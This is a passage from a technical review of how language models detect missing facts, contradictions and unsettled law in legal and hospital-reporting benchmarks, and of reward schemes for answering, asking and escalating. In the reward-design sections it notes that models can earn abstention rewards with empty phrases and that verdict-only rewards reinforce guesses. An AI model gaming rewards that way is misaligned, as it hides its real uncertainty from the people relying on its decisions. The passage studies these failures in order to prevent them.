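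Demir tested whether models notice that an authority is missing, using CaseHOLD, a collection of US legal citations. Each question is a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model has to choose which of five holdings belongs there. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it correct in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions by replacing the true holding with a similarly worded one from another case.

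He compared six ordinary language models with four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The ordinary models rarely abstained when the right holding was present, but often chose a wrong holding when it wasn't. The most cautious decision model, Jev, made the opposite trade:

| Model | Chose a holding when none was correct | Abstained when a correct holding was present |
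|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |

In a pilot with another ordinary model, GPT-6 Luna, Demir also asked for a confidence score. When the model wrongly chose a holding, its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will report low confidence when it lacks the right authority.

Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed. Compared with Gemini alone, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, but it raised unnecessary reviews, where people had to check a question even though the right holding was present, from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir tried treating a wrong citation as 1, 5 and 10 times as bad, but knew of no study that had measured the real ratio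 for legal research. The penalties in the ask-first calculation are also unmeasured.

His experiment covers only one kind of missing authority. Authority may also be missing because a court has overruled the available decision or because that decision comes from the wrong jurisdiction. Choosing "none of these" also rejects the listed holdings without identifying what to look for. In the pay-cut case, a useful response would be to request decisions on grade-wide cuts by employers who were losing money.

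*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) comes closer to testing such a request. It gave models Korean legal questions with all, some or none of the statutes needed to answer them, and the models had to choose the missing statute or reply that no more were needed. GPT-5 with low reasoning effort was right 97% of the time when it had every statute, but only 65% when it had some of them. With minimal effort it scored 72% on the incomplete sets, so more reasoning made it worse at detecting that a statute was missing.

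Jung and colleagues suggest that the models may fill gaps from memory. Demir's results show that models can remember a lot of case law. In a smaller test, Gemini chose the right holding in 74% of the questions when given only the case's citation. Memory can help a model reach the right answer, but the reader still lacks the authority needed to check it.

A developer can reward searching by giving the model a research tool and scoring whether it retrieves the decision that the verifier relies on. Without such a tool, the model should name the kind of authority it needs. If only fact requests and escalations earned a reward, that reply would count as a failure, even though it could be the most useful one. If a thorough search finds nothing that settles the question, the model should escalate.

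### Provisions nobody has encoded

A verifier can also be missing part of the law. Colorado's statute has more than twenty grounds for a full award, and an unreasonable pay cut is only one. Another covers workers who quit because their employer broke a written employment contract, as long as they first used every remedy in the contract for settling disputes. Suppose the worker's contract guaranteed $35 an hour and she met that condition. She could then win even if her pay cut was reasonable. If we leave aside the other grounds and the rules on disqualification:

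eligible = pay-cut ground OR contract ground

A verifier that contained only the pay-cut ground would return "not eligible" and reward the model for a wrongful denial. This error is worse than an unnecessary "undetermined" because the developer cannot tell from the verdict that a provision is missing.

The encoder can reduce the risk by adding a placeholder for each provision that nobody has translated yet. The program tries the placeholder as both true and false, just as it would with a missing fact. If the pay-cut ground succeeds, the untranslated contract ground cannot change the verdict. If the pay-cut ground fails, the verdict depends on the placeholder, so the program should report that the case is outside its coverage.

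Once the model is deployed, such a case should go to a person who can read the provision and apply it. The law may be clear, leaving nothing for an official to settle. During training, the developer should leave the case out until somebody encodes the provision, because the verifier can't determine which answer to reward. This could exclude many cases, since the hand-encoding that Afane and colleagues describe never scaled.

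Placeholders work only for provisions the encoder knows about. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues point out that judges sometimes add exceptions to avoid counterintuitive results, and that automated matching may overlook the circumstances that lead to those exceptions. Their scheme therefore marks details that are more specific than the rule requires, such as the vehicle being an agricultural tractor. A verifier could pass those details to a human reviewer along with its verdict, even when the encoded rule gives a clear yes or no.

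## How well current models recognise each cause

Current models notice a missing fact more often than an unsettled rule, at least on *PSEBench*, Han and colleagues' hospital-reporting benchmark, which has a different correct response for each cause. Other researchers have tested only missing or contradictory facts. Their success rates on missing facts range from about 4% to 92%, depending largely on what the prompt allowed and what counted as success.

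### How clause cards separate the causes

Minnesota hospitals must report 29 kinds of adverse event to the state. One is a death or serious injury associated with a medication error, and official guidance sets out what counts and what doesn't.

Han and colleagues turned this policy into test cases using clause cards. A clause card describes a group of events that all get the same answer for the same legal reasons. It lists the legal conditions that decide the answer, each marked true or false, and the plain facts that show whether each condition holds. A language model drafted the cards, and people then checked and corrected them.

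One card covers patients seriously harmed by a drug that staff could have known was dangerous for them. The hospital must report the event if three conditions hold: the patient died or suffered a serious injury, the drug probably contributed, and a serious risk was already known.

A language model then fills in the facts and writes a realistic incident report. In one reportable example, a patient receives promethazine, collapses about ten minutes later and needs 72 hours of intensive care. The patient's record already showed a heart abnormality that makes promethazine dangerous, and the ordering system had displayed a warning.

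The missing-fact version leaves out the heart abnormality and the warning. The event is reportable if staff could have known about the danger, but not if nobody could reasonably have anticipated the reaction. The doubt is factual because the verdict depends on how the missing facts are filled in. An automated check rejects the report if it mentions that something is unknown, or if a reader could work out the withheld fact from the rest, so the model being tested has to notice the omission by itself. Han and colleagues wrote 66 such omissions, which produced the 1,362 missing-fact cases.

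The 257 uncertain cases come from 11 other cards. These cards cover gaps and contradictions in the policy, as well as exclusions whose general wording leaves their scope unclear. Such exclusions are open-textured, like "unreasonable" in the pay-cut case. For example, the medication rule excludes "reasonable differences in clinical judgment on drug selection and dose". If two groups of specialists formally disagree about a dose, more clinical facts may not settle whether their difference is reasonable.

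The expert check described earlier supports the labels, but the two patient-safety experts reviewed the cases together and could see the intended label. The law students' low initial agreement about open-textured words suggests that the experts might not have chosen the same labels if they had worked separately.

### What the models had to do

The model receives the incident report and the full policy. It has at most ten turns, and on each it outputs either one specific factual question or a final answer of "reportable", "non-reportable" or "uncertain". A second model, GPT-5.2, answers the questions from the list of facts behind the case. It refuses vague questions and replies that it has no record of any fact that isn't on the list.

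The prompt tells the model to ask when a fact is missing and to answer "uncertain", which sends the event to a human expert, only when the law itself leaves the question open. The results therefore show how well models apply this distinction once it has been explained to them, but not whether they would draw it unprompted.

Han and colleagues score each skill with F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-5 scored 77.7 for detecting missing facts but only 12.8 for detecting uncertain policy. GPT-5.5 scored 82.2 and 79.7, respectively.

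The two scores aren't directly comparable, because 27% of the cases lack a fact and only 5% are uncertain. A model that asked a question in every case would score 42.3 for missing facts, while one that answered "uncertain" in every case would score 9.6 for uncertain policy. GPT-5's 12.8 is barely better than that. A fairer comparison is recall, the share of each kind of case in which the model responded correctly:

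| Model | Asked a question when a fact was missing | Answered "uncertain" when the policy was unsettled | Share of its "uncertain" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 65% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 67% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 8% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 38% | 35% |

All twelve general-purpose models in the test recognised missing facts more often than unsettled policy. The other three, which had extra medical training, almost never recognised either. They asked no questions in about 99% of the missing-fact cases. Han and colleagues suggest that clinical training may favour confident, single-turn answers.

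When models failed to escalate an uncertain case, they usually called the event reportable. GPT-5 called 72% of the uncertain cases reportable, and GPT-5.5 still did so for 32%. GPT-5.5 escalated 172 cases as "uncertain", 171 of them correctly, but it missed a third of the cases that needed escalation. Claude Opus 4.7 missed more of these cases and also escalated many others that it should have decided.

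Overall accuracy hides most of these failures because so few of the cases were uncertain. GPT-5 gave the right final verdict in 90% of all cases, even though it almost never escalates.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 come from the same developer and ran at the same default reasoning setting, so neither factor explains the difference between them. The models that wrote the most before answering were not the most accurate. GPT-5-nano wrote the most per case but finished in the bottom half for accuracy.

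### Whether the questions and escalations were useful

A model gets credit for detecting a missing fact if it asks any question. This rule is generous to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that asked at least one question in 86% of the missing-fact cases and at least four in 60% of them. When it asked, its questions uncovered only about a quarter of the withheld facts.

In the cases where GPT-5.5 asked questions, it uncovered 68% of the withheld facts. It usually asked only one question, but just over half of the 66 omissions involved more than one fact. An unasked question isn't always a mistake, because the answer to the first can make the others irrelevant.

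Models also reached the right verdict without asking for the missing fact. GPT-5 asked nothing in 26% of the missing-fact cases but gave the wrong final verdict in only 11%, so in at least 15% it decided correctly without the fact it needed. A reward based only on the final verdict would reinforce those guesses.

A useful escalation has to make clear which question remains open. Han and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check whether each model's explanation dealt correctly with the legal conditions on the clause card. In the uncertain cases that the models escalated, GPT-5.5's explanations covered 82% of the conditions and Gemini 3.1 Pro's covered 63%. The two models escalated about equally often, but officials reading Gemini's explanations would more often have to work out the difficulty themselves.

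### How far the hospital results carry over to law

Each of the 11 uncertain cards produced between 20 and 25 cases, so a model that misunderstands one passage of the policy can get more than 20 cases wrong at once. The one-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on these cases therefore means little. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is more reliable, because GPT-5.5 got 151 more uncertain cases right, and a gain that large must involve at least seven of the 11 cards. Even so, 11 gaps in one state's hospital policy are a narrow basis for predicting how models will handle "unreasonable", "good cause" or "negligent".

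The uncertain reports are also longer, averaging 281 words, compared with 170 for complete cases and 109 for missing-fact cases. A rule that labelled every report of more than 267 words "uncertain" would have an F1 of at least 46. Eleven of the 15 models scored lower. Developers who train on such cases should first make the lengths similar, or a model could learn to escalate files just because they are long.

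The source of information in the hospital test is also more helpful than most legal clients, because it answers specific questions accurately and has no stake in the result. *DLawBench* (2026) tests legal consultations over several turns and separates what the client believes from what the court record shows. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.562 on its "Resolution" measure, and models did worse when clients most needed professional guidance. Models also sometimes based their analysis on a client's misunderstanding of the law. If the worker said her employer's losses were irrelevant, such a model might not ask about the accounts, which could decide the case on one admissible reading.

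### Why results on missing facts differ so much

*LexPilot*, the benchmark of Chinese civil consultations, began with a pilot study of how three models reply when a layperson leaves out important details. Only 4.2% to 7.3% of replies told the user that details were missing. Another 34% to 41% predicted the outcome outright, and 20% to 32% gave general advice without discussing the missing details.

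Models did much better in a test on tax cases. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, removed a number that the calculation needed, such as the taxpayer's income. Six models declined to give an amount in 27% to 92% of these cases.

One reason for the difference is whether the prompt offers a way to abstain. The tax prompt told models to return an empty value if the facts didn't determine the answer. Afane and colleagues show how much this can matter. They gave models the same unemployment-insurance questions under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that models could withhold one. The stricter prompt told models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to specify what they needed.

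Of the 250 questions, 56% lacked at least one critical fact. Under the standard prompt, four systems recognised an average of 15% of these. Three of the four also received the stricter prompt:

| Model | Inconclusive cases: standard prompt | Inconclusive cases: stricter prompt | Complete cases: standard prompt | Complete cases: stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 90% | 85% | 68% |
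| Gemini 3 | 15% | 65% | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 44% | 84% | 90% |

The stricter prompt tripled GPT-5.2's score on inconclusive cases, but it also made the model withhold decisions when the facts were sufficient. Sonnet improved on both kinds of case, so abstaining more doesn't always reduce accuracy when the facts are sufficient. Sonnet still missed more than half of the inconclusive cases.

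GPT-5.2 scored both 30% and 90% on the same questions, so differences between models can't explain the whole range of results. In the tax test, it abstained in 60% of the cases with a missing number.

The results also depend on how obvious the gap is. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the cases that lacked four critical facts, compared with its 30% average. A case with one fact missing looks much more like a complete one. For example, the silent-record version of the pay-cut claim lacks only the objection.

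Laypeople create such gaps without noticing. In another pilot study for *LexPilot*, 16 undergraduates read about a civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory as if seeking advice. The law students included 87% of the details that experts had marked as important, while the others included 68% in descriptions that were almost as long.

Models often assume missing information instead of reporting that it is missing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which models silently supplied a value for omitted information 41.1% of the time. In the tax test, Qwen3.7-Plus returned a liability of $0 in 47% of the cases with a missing number. Under Afane and colleagues' standard prompt, Sonnet 4.5 found the claimant ineligible in 68% of the inconclusive cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

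A third reason is that the tests count different things as success. Returning an empty value is enough in the tax test, and asking any question is enough for the hospital detection score. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) also requires the model to identify what is missing. Its 58 complete legal queries and 144 versions with gaps cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions, and practising attorneys annotated them. The median recall across ten frontier models was 0.44, so a typical model found fewer than half of the missing elements.

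The best score on that task was an F2 of 0.46. F2 resembles F1 but gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

A similar test by Chen and colleagues includes a query about a goat that injured two farmhands. The query leaves out which state's law applies and who owns the goat. If a model asks about the state but not the owner, and adds two irrelevant questions, its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2, which gives an F2 of about 0.45. A reply with these flaws can therefore score near the best in *InsufficiencyBench*.

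*LexPilot*'s main experiment also measures the effect of asking too much, by giving ten models equal numbers of complete and incomplete consultations. The prompt told them to ask when they lacked a crucial detail and otherwise to predict the verdict. The score averages the F1 for the two kinds of consultation, so a model that always asked would get only 0.33. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.72. Even after asking, the models predicted verdicts about 24% worse, in relative terms, for incomplete consultations than for the complete versions.

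A high detection rate can be misleading without complete cases for comparison. In a separate task, Sadowski and Chudziak asked the models only to check whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. The models reported a missing fact in 95% to 100% of the cases with a number removed, but also in 80% of the original cases, which had accepted answers. They typically pointed out that the file didn't mention deductions, age or blindness.

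A strict reader could ask for those details, but the people who wrote the cases expected readers to assume the ordinary situation. Afane and colleagues dealt with the same problem by instructing models, in their stricter prompt, to assume that a claimant was available for work and had earned enough to qualify unless otherwise stated.

### What a checklist adds

Afane and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of error by separating the search for gaps from the decision. Their method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), uses three language-model agents in turn:

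1. The first lists every requirement in the statute, the guidance and the relevant case law.
2. The second compares the list with the facts and marks each requirement "satisfied" or "unaddressed".
3. The third reviews those marks, overturns any that are legally insufficient, and judges whether the remaining gaps could change the outcome.

If missing information could change the outcome, SPEC answers "inconclusive" and identifies that information. Otherwise it decides the claim. Using Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was correct in 89% of complete cases and 89% of inconclusive ones.

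The separate review seems to matter most. Accuracy on inconclusive cases fell to 70% when the second and third agents were merged. GPT-5.2, given a single prompt with instructions to reason step by step and look for gaps, was 87% accurate on inconclusive cases but only 74% accurate on complete ones. The drawback of SPEC is that it needs several model calls for each claim.

How much SPEC helps in practice depends on how many files are incomplete. Adjudicators in the study mentioned earlier sought more facts in 87% of claims, and Afane and colleagues suggest that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger with real claims than in their test. That is true in comparison with the standard prompt. But suppose those adjudicators were right to seek more facts each time, and each system kept its measured accuracy:

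overall accuracy = 0.87 × accuracy on inconclusive cases + 0.13 × accuracy on complete cases

GPT-5.2 would score 37% with the standard prompt and 87% with the stricter one, while SPEC would score 89%. SPEC's lead over the stricter prompt would be two points, down from nine in the test. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.2 would still mishandle about a third of the claims with complete files, mostly by delaying the decision.

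SPEC also has no separate output for open texture. In the full-record version of the pay-cut case, the second agent has to choose "satisfied" or "unaddressed" for the requirement that the cut was unreasonable. If it chooses "satisfied", the system can decide a question that competent adjudicators dispute. If it chooses "unaddressed" and the third agent agrees, the system asks for more facts when none are missing. The test behind the 89% result left out such cases.

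### Models that overlook contradictory facts

A model should also ask for facts when the ones it has contradict each other, but models that notice a missing number often calculate an answer despite a contradiction. Sadowski and Chudziak took 91 cases from SARA, the set of US tax cases described earlier, and made 108 contradictory versions by inserting a statement that conflicted with one in the original. One version states that Alice and Bob file their taxes separately in 2017 and also that they file jointly. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the same amount as for the original case.

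The four models that were most accurate on the original cases abstained in at most 15% of the contradictory ones. They gave the original answer in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases without indicating a problem. But when a needed number was missing, they almost never gave the original answer, even when they didn't abstain.

When the researchers prompted the same four models to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, the models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini, for example, now identified that Alice and Bob could not file both jointly and separately. The researchers then had this check override the calculation whenever it reported a contradiction. This raised the models' abstention rates to between 77% and 83% and lowered their accuracy on the original cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

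Running the calculation several times was a poor substitute for the check. The four models changed their answers across three runs in only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases. Some ran at a setting that reduces random variation, so more varied sampling might have caught more of these cases. But repeated sampling cannot detect a contradiction that a model resolves the same way every time.

Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the calculation because one step has no input, while a contradiction gives the model two inputs to choose from. They did not test this explanation. They also removed only numbers and contradicted only categories, such as marital status, so part of the difference may come from the type of fact. If their explanation is right, a model deciding the pay-cut claim might adopt either the worker's or her manager's account of whether she objected. A separate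 check for conflicts would give it a reason to ask for evidence before choosing.

The check worked best on plain contradictions. The four models detected 95% to 97% of the conflicts about joint or separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those between having a child and having "no dependents". Many of the missed conflicts may not be real, because a child counts as a dependent only if tests of age, residence and support are met. "No dependents" looks like a fact but contains a legal conclusion, which the agreed-facts test would keep off the list of what happened. A model given this phrase should ask how old the child is, where the child lives and who provides support.

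## Rewards for answering, asking for facts and escalating

Prompts that tell a model to withhold unsupported answers can also make it withhold answers it should give. Training offers finer control because the developer sets the reward for each response. The simplest scheme gives every abstention the same reward. This teaches a model how sure to be before it answers, but not whether to ask a claimant for more facts or refer the case to an official.

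### One payment for every abstention

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs *c* and an abstention earns *a*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Answering beats abstaining when this is more than *a*, which happens when:

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.65, so a model that is 60% sure should abstain and one that is 70% sure should answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 0.83.

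Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained a small Llama model on factual questions with this kind of reward, setting *c* at 1 and trying three values of *a*. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) writes the scheme in the same general form. Before training, the model gave wrong answers to 43.5% of the questions and abstained on about 8%. The results after training were:

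| Reward for abstaining | Threshold from the formula | Abstained | Answered wrongly | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

The model abstained more when the reward for abstaining was higher, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of zero, because it gave the highest score when they subtracted wrong answers from correct ones. But that score also counts an abstention as zero, so it favours a reward of zero. If a user values an abstention at half a correct answer, the 0.5 reward scores higher, by about 52 points to 49. The best reward therefore depends on what an abstention is worth to the user. *Knowing When to Quit* defines its fixed reward this way, as the usefulness of whatever happens after the model stops.

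In the pay-cut claim, that usefulness depends on who receives the case. Suppose a trainer scores answers against how each claim eventually ended. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that the worker objected in the silent-record version, and that adjudicators split evenly on the full-record version. The model's best guess then falls below the 0.65 threshold in both versions, so it should abstain. The formula uses only the chance that an answer is wrong, so the reason for the doubt doesn't affect the reward.

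Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, note that a fixed penalty for declining a case is a special case of deferral in which the next decision maker's loss is constant. Here the loss depends on who is asked which question. The worker can easily say whether she objected but cannot rule on "unreasonable". An official can rule on that standard but doesn't know what she said to her manager.

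Some systems can ignore the cause of doubt because they have only one place to send a case. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior model passes a query to a senior one based on a running estimate of whether its own answer will be correct. A legal model has at least two options, asking for facts and escalating, so it also needs to identify the cause of doubt.

### Unsure models and undetermined cases

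A model can abstain because it is unsure of an answer that the law and the record already determine. For example, a model that has misunderstood the rule might decline to answer even when the worker admits that she never objected. This kind of hedge does less harm than a wrong answer, so a trainer might give it a small reward, but the correct answer should get a larger one.

In the silent-record version, "undetermined" is the correct verdict. The verifier can prove this, so the trainer can reward abstaining as much as a correct yes or no. An answer of "eligible" counts as wrong even if it later turns out that the worker had objected, because the record did not support that answer when the model gave it.

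The probability *p* in the formula must therefore be the chance that an answer matches the verifier's verdict. A model that knows the facts leave out whether the worker objected should set *p* to zero for both "yes" and "no", even if it thinks the worker probably did object.

Wei and colleagues tried to identify the questions on which abstaining deserved the full reward by testing the model. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. On those questions, abstaining earned 1 and any other response earned −1. Adding this rule to the scheme in which abstaining earned 0 lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 25.6 to 23.2. The researchers attribute the drop to fixing the labels before training, which meant the labels did not change as the model's knowledge did. Labels computed from a statute and a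 record avoid that problem because they describe the case, which stays the same as the model learns.

Other researchers have labeled each question as answerable or not. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) rewards abstention on under-specified questions and penalizes it on well-defined ones. *Abstain-R1* does the same, but it is unusual in deducting 1 for refusing an answerable question and nothing for answering it wrongly.

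That balance makes it valuable to know what is missing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering an answerable question correctly. If it can name the missing fact, which earns the full 1 on an unanswerable question, it should abstain once the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60%. If it can only say "I don't know", which earns 0.3, that threshold rises to 83%.

### Separate payments for asking and escalating

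If a verifier reports why a verdict is undetermined, the reward can depend on the cause. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Verdict determined | Fact missing | Law open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes or no | 1 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Any other yes or no | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fact request | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Escalation | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
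| Plain "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example penalises a needless escalation more than a needless fact request because escalation uses an official's time. The reward for the right kind of abstention could be the full 1, but the example sets it at 0.6, which makes a model slightly more likely to answer. A model that will answer correctly if the case is determined should request a fact once its estimated probability that one is missing exceeds 43%. If the reward for the right request were 1, the threshold would be 38%.

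Now suppose the model knows that the case is undetermined but not why. Let *m* be the chance that a fact is missing, so that 1 − *m* is the chance that the law is open. The average payoffs are:

asking = 0.6*m* − 0.2(1 − *m*) = 0.8*m* − 0.2

escalating = 0.6(1 − *m*) − 0.6*m* = 0.6 − 1.2*m*

Asking earns a higher average reward than escalating when *m* is above 0.4. At *m* = 0.5, for instance, asking earns 0.2 and escalating earns 0. At *m* = 0.4 both earn 0.12, and at any other value the better of the two earns more, so the model always does better by choosing between them than by saying "I don't know".

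The trainer can move this threshold by changing the payments. If the right kind of abstention earns *R*, a needless request costs *x* and a needless escalation costs *y*, the model should ask when:

*m* > (*R* + *x*) / (2*R* + *x* + *y*)

Equal penalties put the threshold at 0.5. A trainer who wanted the model to ask at anything above 0.2 could raise *y* to 2.6 and keep the other rewards and penalties fixed. But then the penalty for a needless escalation would be far larger than the penalty for a wrong answer, and a model that was unsure whether to escalate might guess instead. The penalty for a needless escalation should stay below the penalty for a wrong answer, which limits how far a trainer can lower the threshold by raising *y*.

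A mixed case belongs in the "fact missing" column as long as asking for facts could still help, because asking is usually less burdensome than escalating. Suppose the file doesn't say whether the worker objected, and no earlier decision settles how "unreasonable" applies. The model earns 0.6 for asking about the objection. If she did object, the verifier checks the longer record and finds that only the legal question is still open, so escalation now earns 0.6. If she did not, the model should answer "not eligible".

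### What an abstention must contain

If the verifier checked only the type of response, a model could easily earn these rewards with empty phrases. The right kind of abstention should therefore earn 0.6 only if its contents also pass a test, and otherwise 0, the same as a plain "I don't know".

A fact request must name a fact in the smallest settling set, which is the smallest group of missing facts that would determine the verdict. In the silent-record version, "Did you object to the pay cut?" passes. "Is there anything else I should know?" fails because it names no fact. A request for the employer's accounts also fails, because a binding decision has already held the cut unreasonable.

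Several projects outside law impose similar tests. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a language model plays the user during training and is told to answer vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all," which give the model being trained no information. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards a question only if the reply reveals something from a hidden part of the file.

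*Asking What Matters* (2026) scores questions about software tasks on four equally weighted qualities: whether they avoid asking for what the user has already said, are specific to the task, can be answered by the user, and seek answers that matter to the task. A legal verifier should also check whether the person can answer. For example, the employer's finances may be in the settling set, but the worker probably can't supply them. The encoder could record who is likely to know each fact, and the verifier could require the request to go to that person.

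*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) pays more for more informative questions. A reference model, which stays unchanged during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after the user's reply. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio:

reward = log(probability after the reply / probability before it)

If the reply raises the correct answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is about 0.59. This reward could work in the silent-record version, where the worker's reply settles the claim, but not in the full-record version, because the law has not fixed a correct answer there.

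When the model makes a valid request, the training program should supply the answer from the complete file and let the model respond again. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) trains a model in a similar way. The model writes a query, a human expert's reply goes into its working text, and the model continues reasoning, querying again if needed.

How a trainer scores the second response affects the first. Suppose a correct final answer adds 1 to the 0.6 for the request. If we assume the model will answer correctly once it has the fact, the expected reward for asking when a fact is missing would be 1.6, and the threshold for asking would drop from 0.4 to about 0.27. The trainer can keep the threshold at 0.4 by scoring the second response as a separate case with a longer record.

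*Clarification as Supervision* (2025) trains a model to describe images for a second model, which answers questions about them. It scores each exchange as a whole, giving 1 for a correct answer without clarification, 0.7 for a correct answer with it and 0 for a wrong answer. The lower score for clarification makes sense there because a fuller description would have made the clarification unnecessary. In the pay-cut case, the worker left out the objection, so the lower score would penalize the model for her omission.

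An escalation must name the disputed term and give two admissible readings that lead to different verdicts on the facts. For the full-record version, it could read: "Was the cut 'unreasonable'? If only local pay rates count, she is eligible. If the employer's losses excuse a cut to the whole grade, she is not." The verifier checks that both readings are admissible, applies each to the record and confirms that the verdicts differ. An escalation fails if it only labels "unreasonable" as vague, because the model could attach that label to any pay-cut claim, including one that the law settles.

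The verifier can run a reading only if it is written in code. The trainer could ask the model to write its reading in code or choose one from the encoder's list, but a list may omit a reading that a lawyer would accept. Alternatively, another language model could match the wording of the answer to a coded reading, much as *Abstain-R1* uses a three-billion-parameter model to judge whether a stated gap agrees with the reference. That model's mistakes would then affect the reward. In every case, a lawyer should review a sample of the escalations that the verifier rejects.

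Evidence from image questions suggests that rewarding models for abstaining for the right reason is worth this trouble. *HumblePRM* (2026) tests models on 931 questions about ambiguous images and counts an abstention only if the model declines because the image doesn't show enough. The untrained model did so 48.66% of the time. Training that rewarded only the final response left the rate at 48.34%, while also scoring the reasoning steps raised it to 61.55%. On clear images, both kinds of training gave roughly the same improvement, so scoring the steps helped only where the model had to recognise the ambiguity.

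### How a group of answers changes the model

GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, has the model write several answers to the same case and compares their scores. Suppose it writes four answers to each version of the pay-cut claim, one of each kind below, and both abstentions contain what they should if they are of the right kind. The payoffs and advantages are:

| Response | Silent record: payoff | Silent record: advantage | Full record: payoff | Full record: advantage |
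|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eligible" | −1 | −0.76 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "Not eligible" | −1 | −0.76 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Fact request | 0.6 | +1.68 | −0.2 | +0.30 |
| Escalation | −0.6 | −0.15 | 0.6 | +1.51 |

For the silent record, the mean payoff is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.66, so training pushes the model strongly towards the fact request, whose payoff is 1.1 above the mean. GRPO limits how far a single update can change the model's probabilities, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

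If every abstention earned 0.3 instead, the fact request and the escalation would each have an advantage of +1 in both versions. Training would make both more likely without teaching the model when to use each.

Even with separate rewards, GRPO reinforces needless fact requests while the model is mostly guessing. The needless request in the full-record version receives a reward of −0.2, but its advantage is positive because two of the other answers scored lower. Once guesses become rare, GRPO discourages these requests instead. In a group with one guess, one needless fact request and two valid escalations, the mean reward is zero and the fact request's advantage is −0.30.

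Wei and colleagues also found that training increased abstention when a group contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and reduced it when the group also contained a correct answer. Early in training, groups without correct answers can be so common that the model stops trying to answer. *KARL* (2026) reports this collapse, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses it mathematically.

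GRPO also teaches a model nothing when every answer in a group earns the same score, because no answer scores above or below the mean. A model that never escalates therefore gives the algorithm no escalations to reinforce. Heydari and Leowald propose sampling again when every answer in a group fails, until the scores differ. A trainer can also start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of good fact requests and escalations. Tong and colleagues found that starting this way made their later training faster and improved the final results.

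### Training models to notice missing information

A reward called SURE, short for Sufficiency-aware Reasoning Efficiency, shows how a trainer can pay for noticing a gap as well as for the final response. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, began with the finding that models typically identified missing information within the first quarter or so of their reasoning and then kept going. Their reward penalizes the text that follows:

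reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*

Accuracy is 1 or 0, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model identifies the missing information in sentence 5 and correctly abstains after 20 sentences in total, the reward is 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 6 instead, the reward is about 0.92.

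The researchers used GRPO to train three models of about four billion parameters and one of eight billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. On average, the models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 0.175 according to the results section, but by 14.7% according to the abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Rewarding accuracy alone also increased abstention and lowered accuracy by only 0.02, but the reasoning stayed much longer. A simple length penalty shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by 0.09.

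SURE counts any abstention as correct, whether the model asks a question, hedges or says "I don't know". Its test set includes both subjective questions and questions with missing facts, so a higher abstention rate doesn't show that a model can identify the reason for abstaining.

The penalty for continuing could also do harm in legal cases. Suppose the worker never objected and the file omits the employer's finances. A model might first identify the missing finances and then correctly reason that they can't affect the outcome. SURE would penalize the sentences containing that reasoning. For legal training, the penalty should begin only after the model has identified a fact in the settling set.

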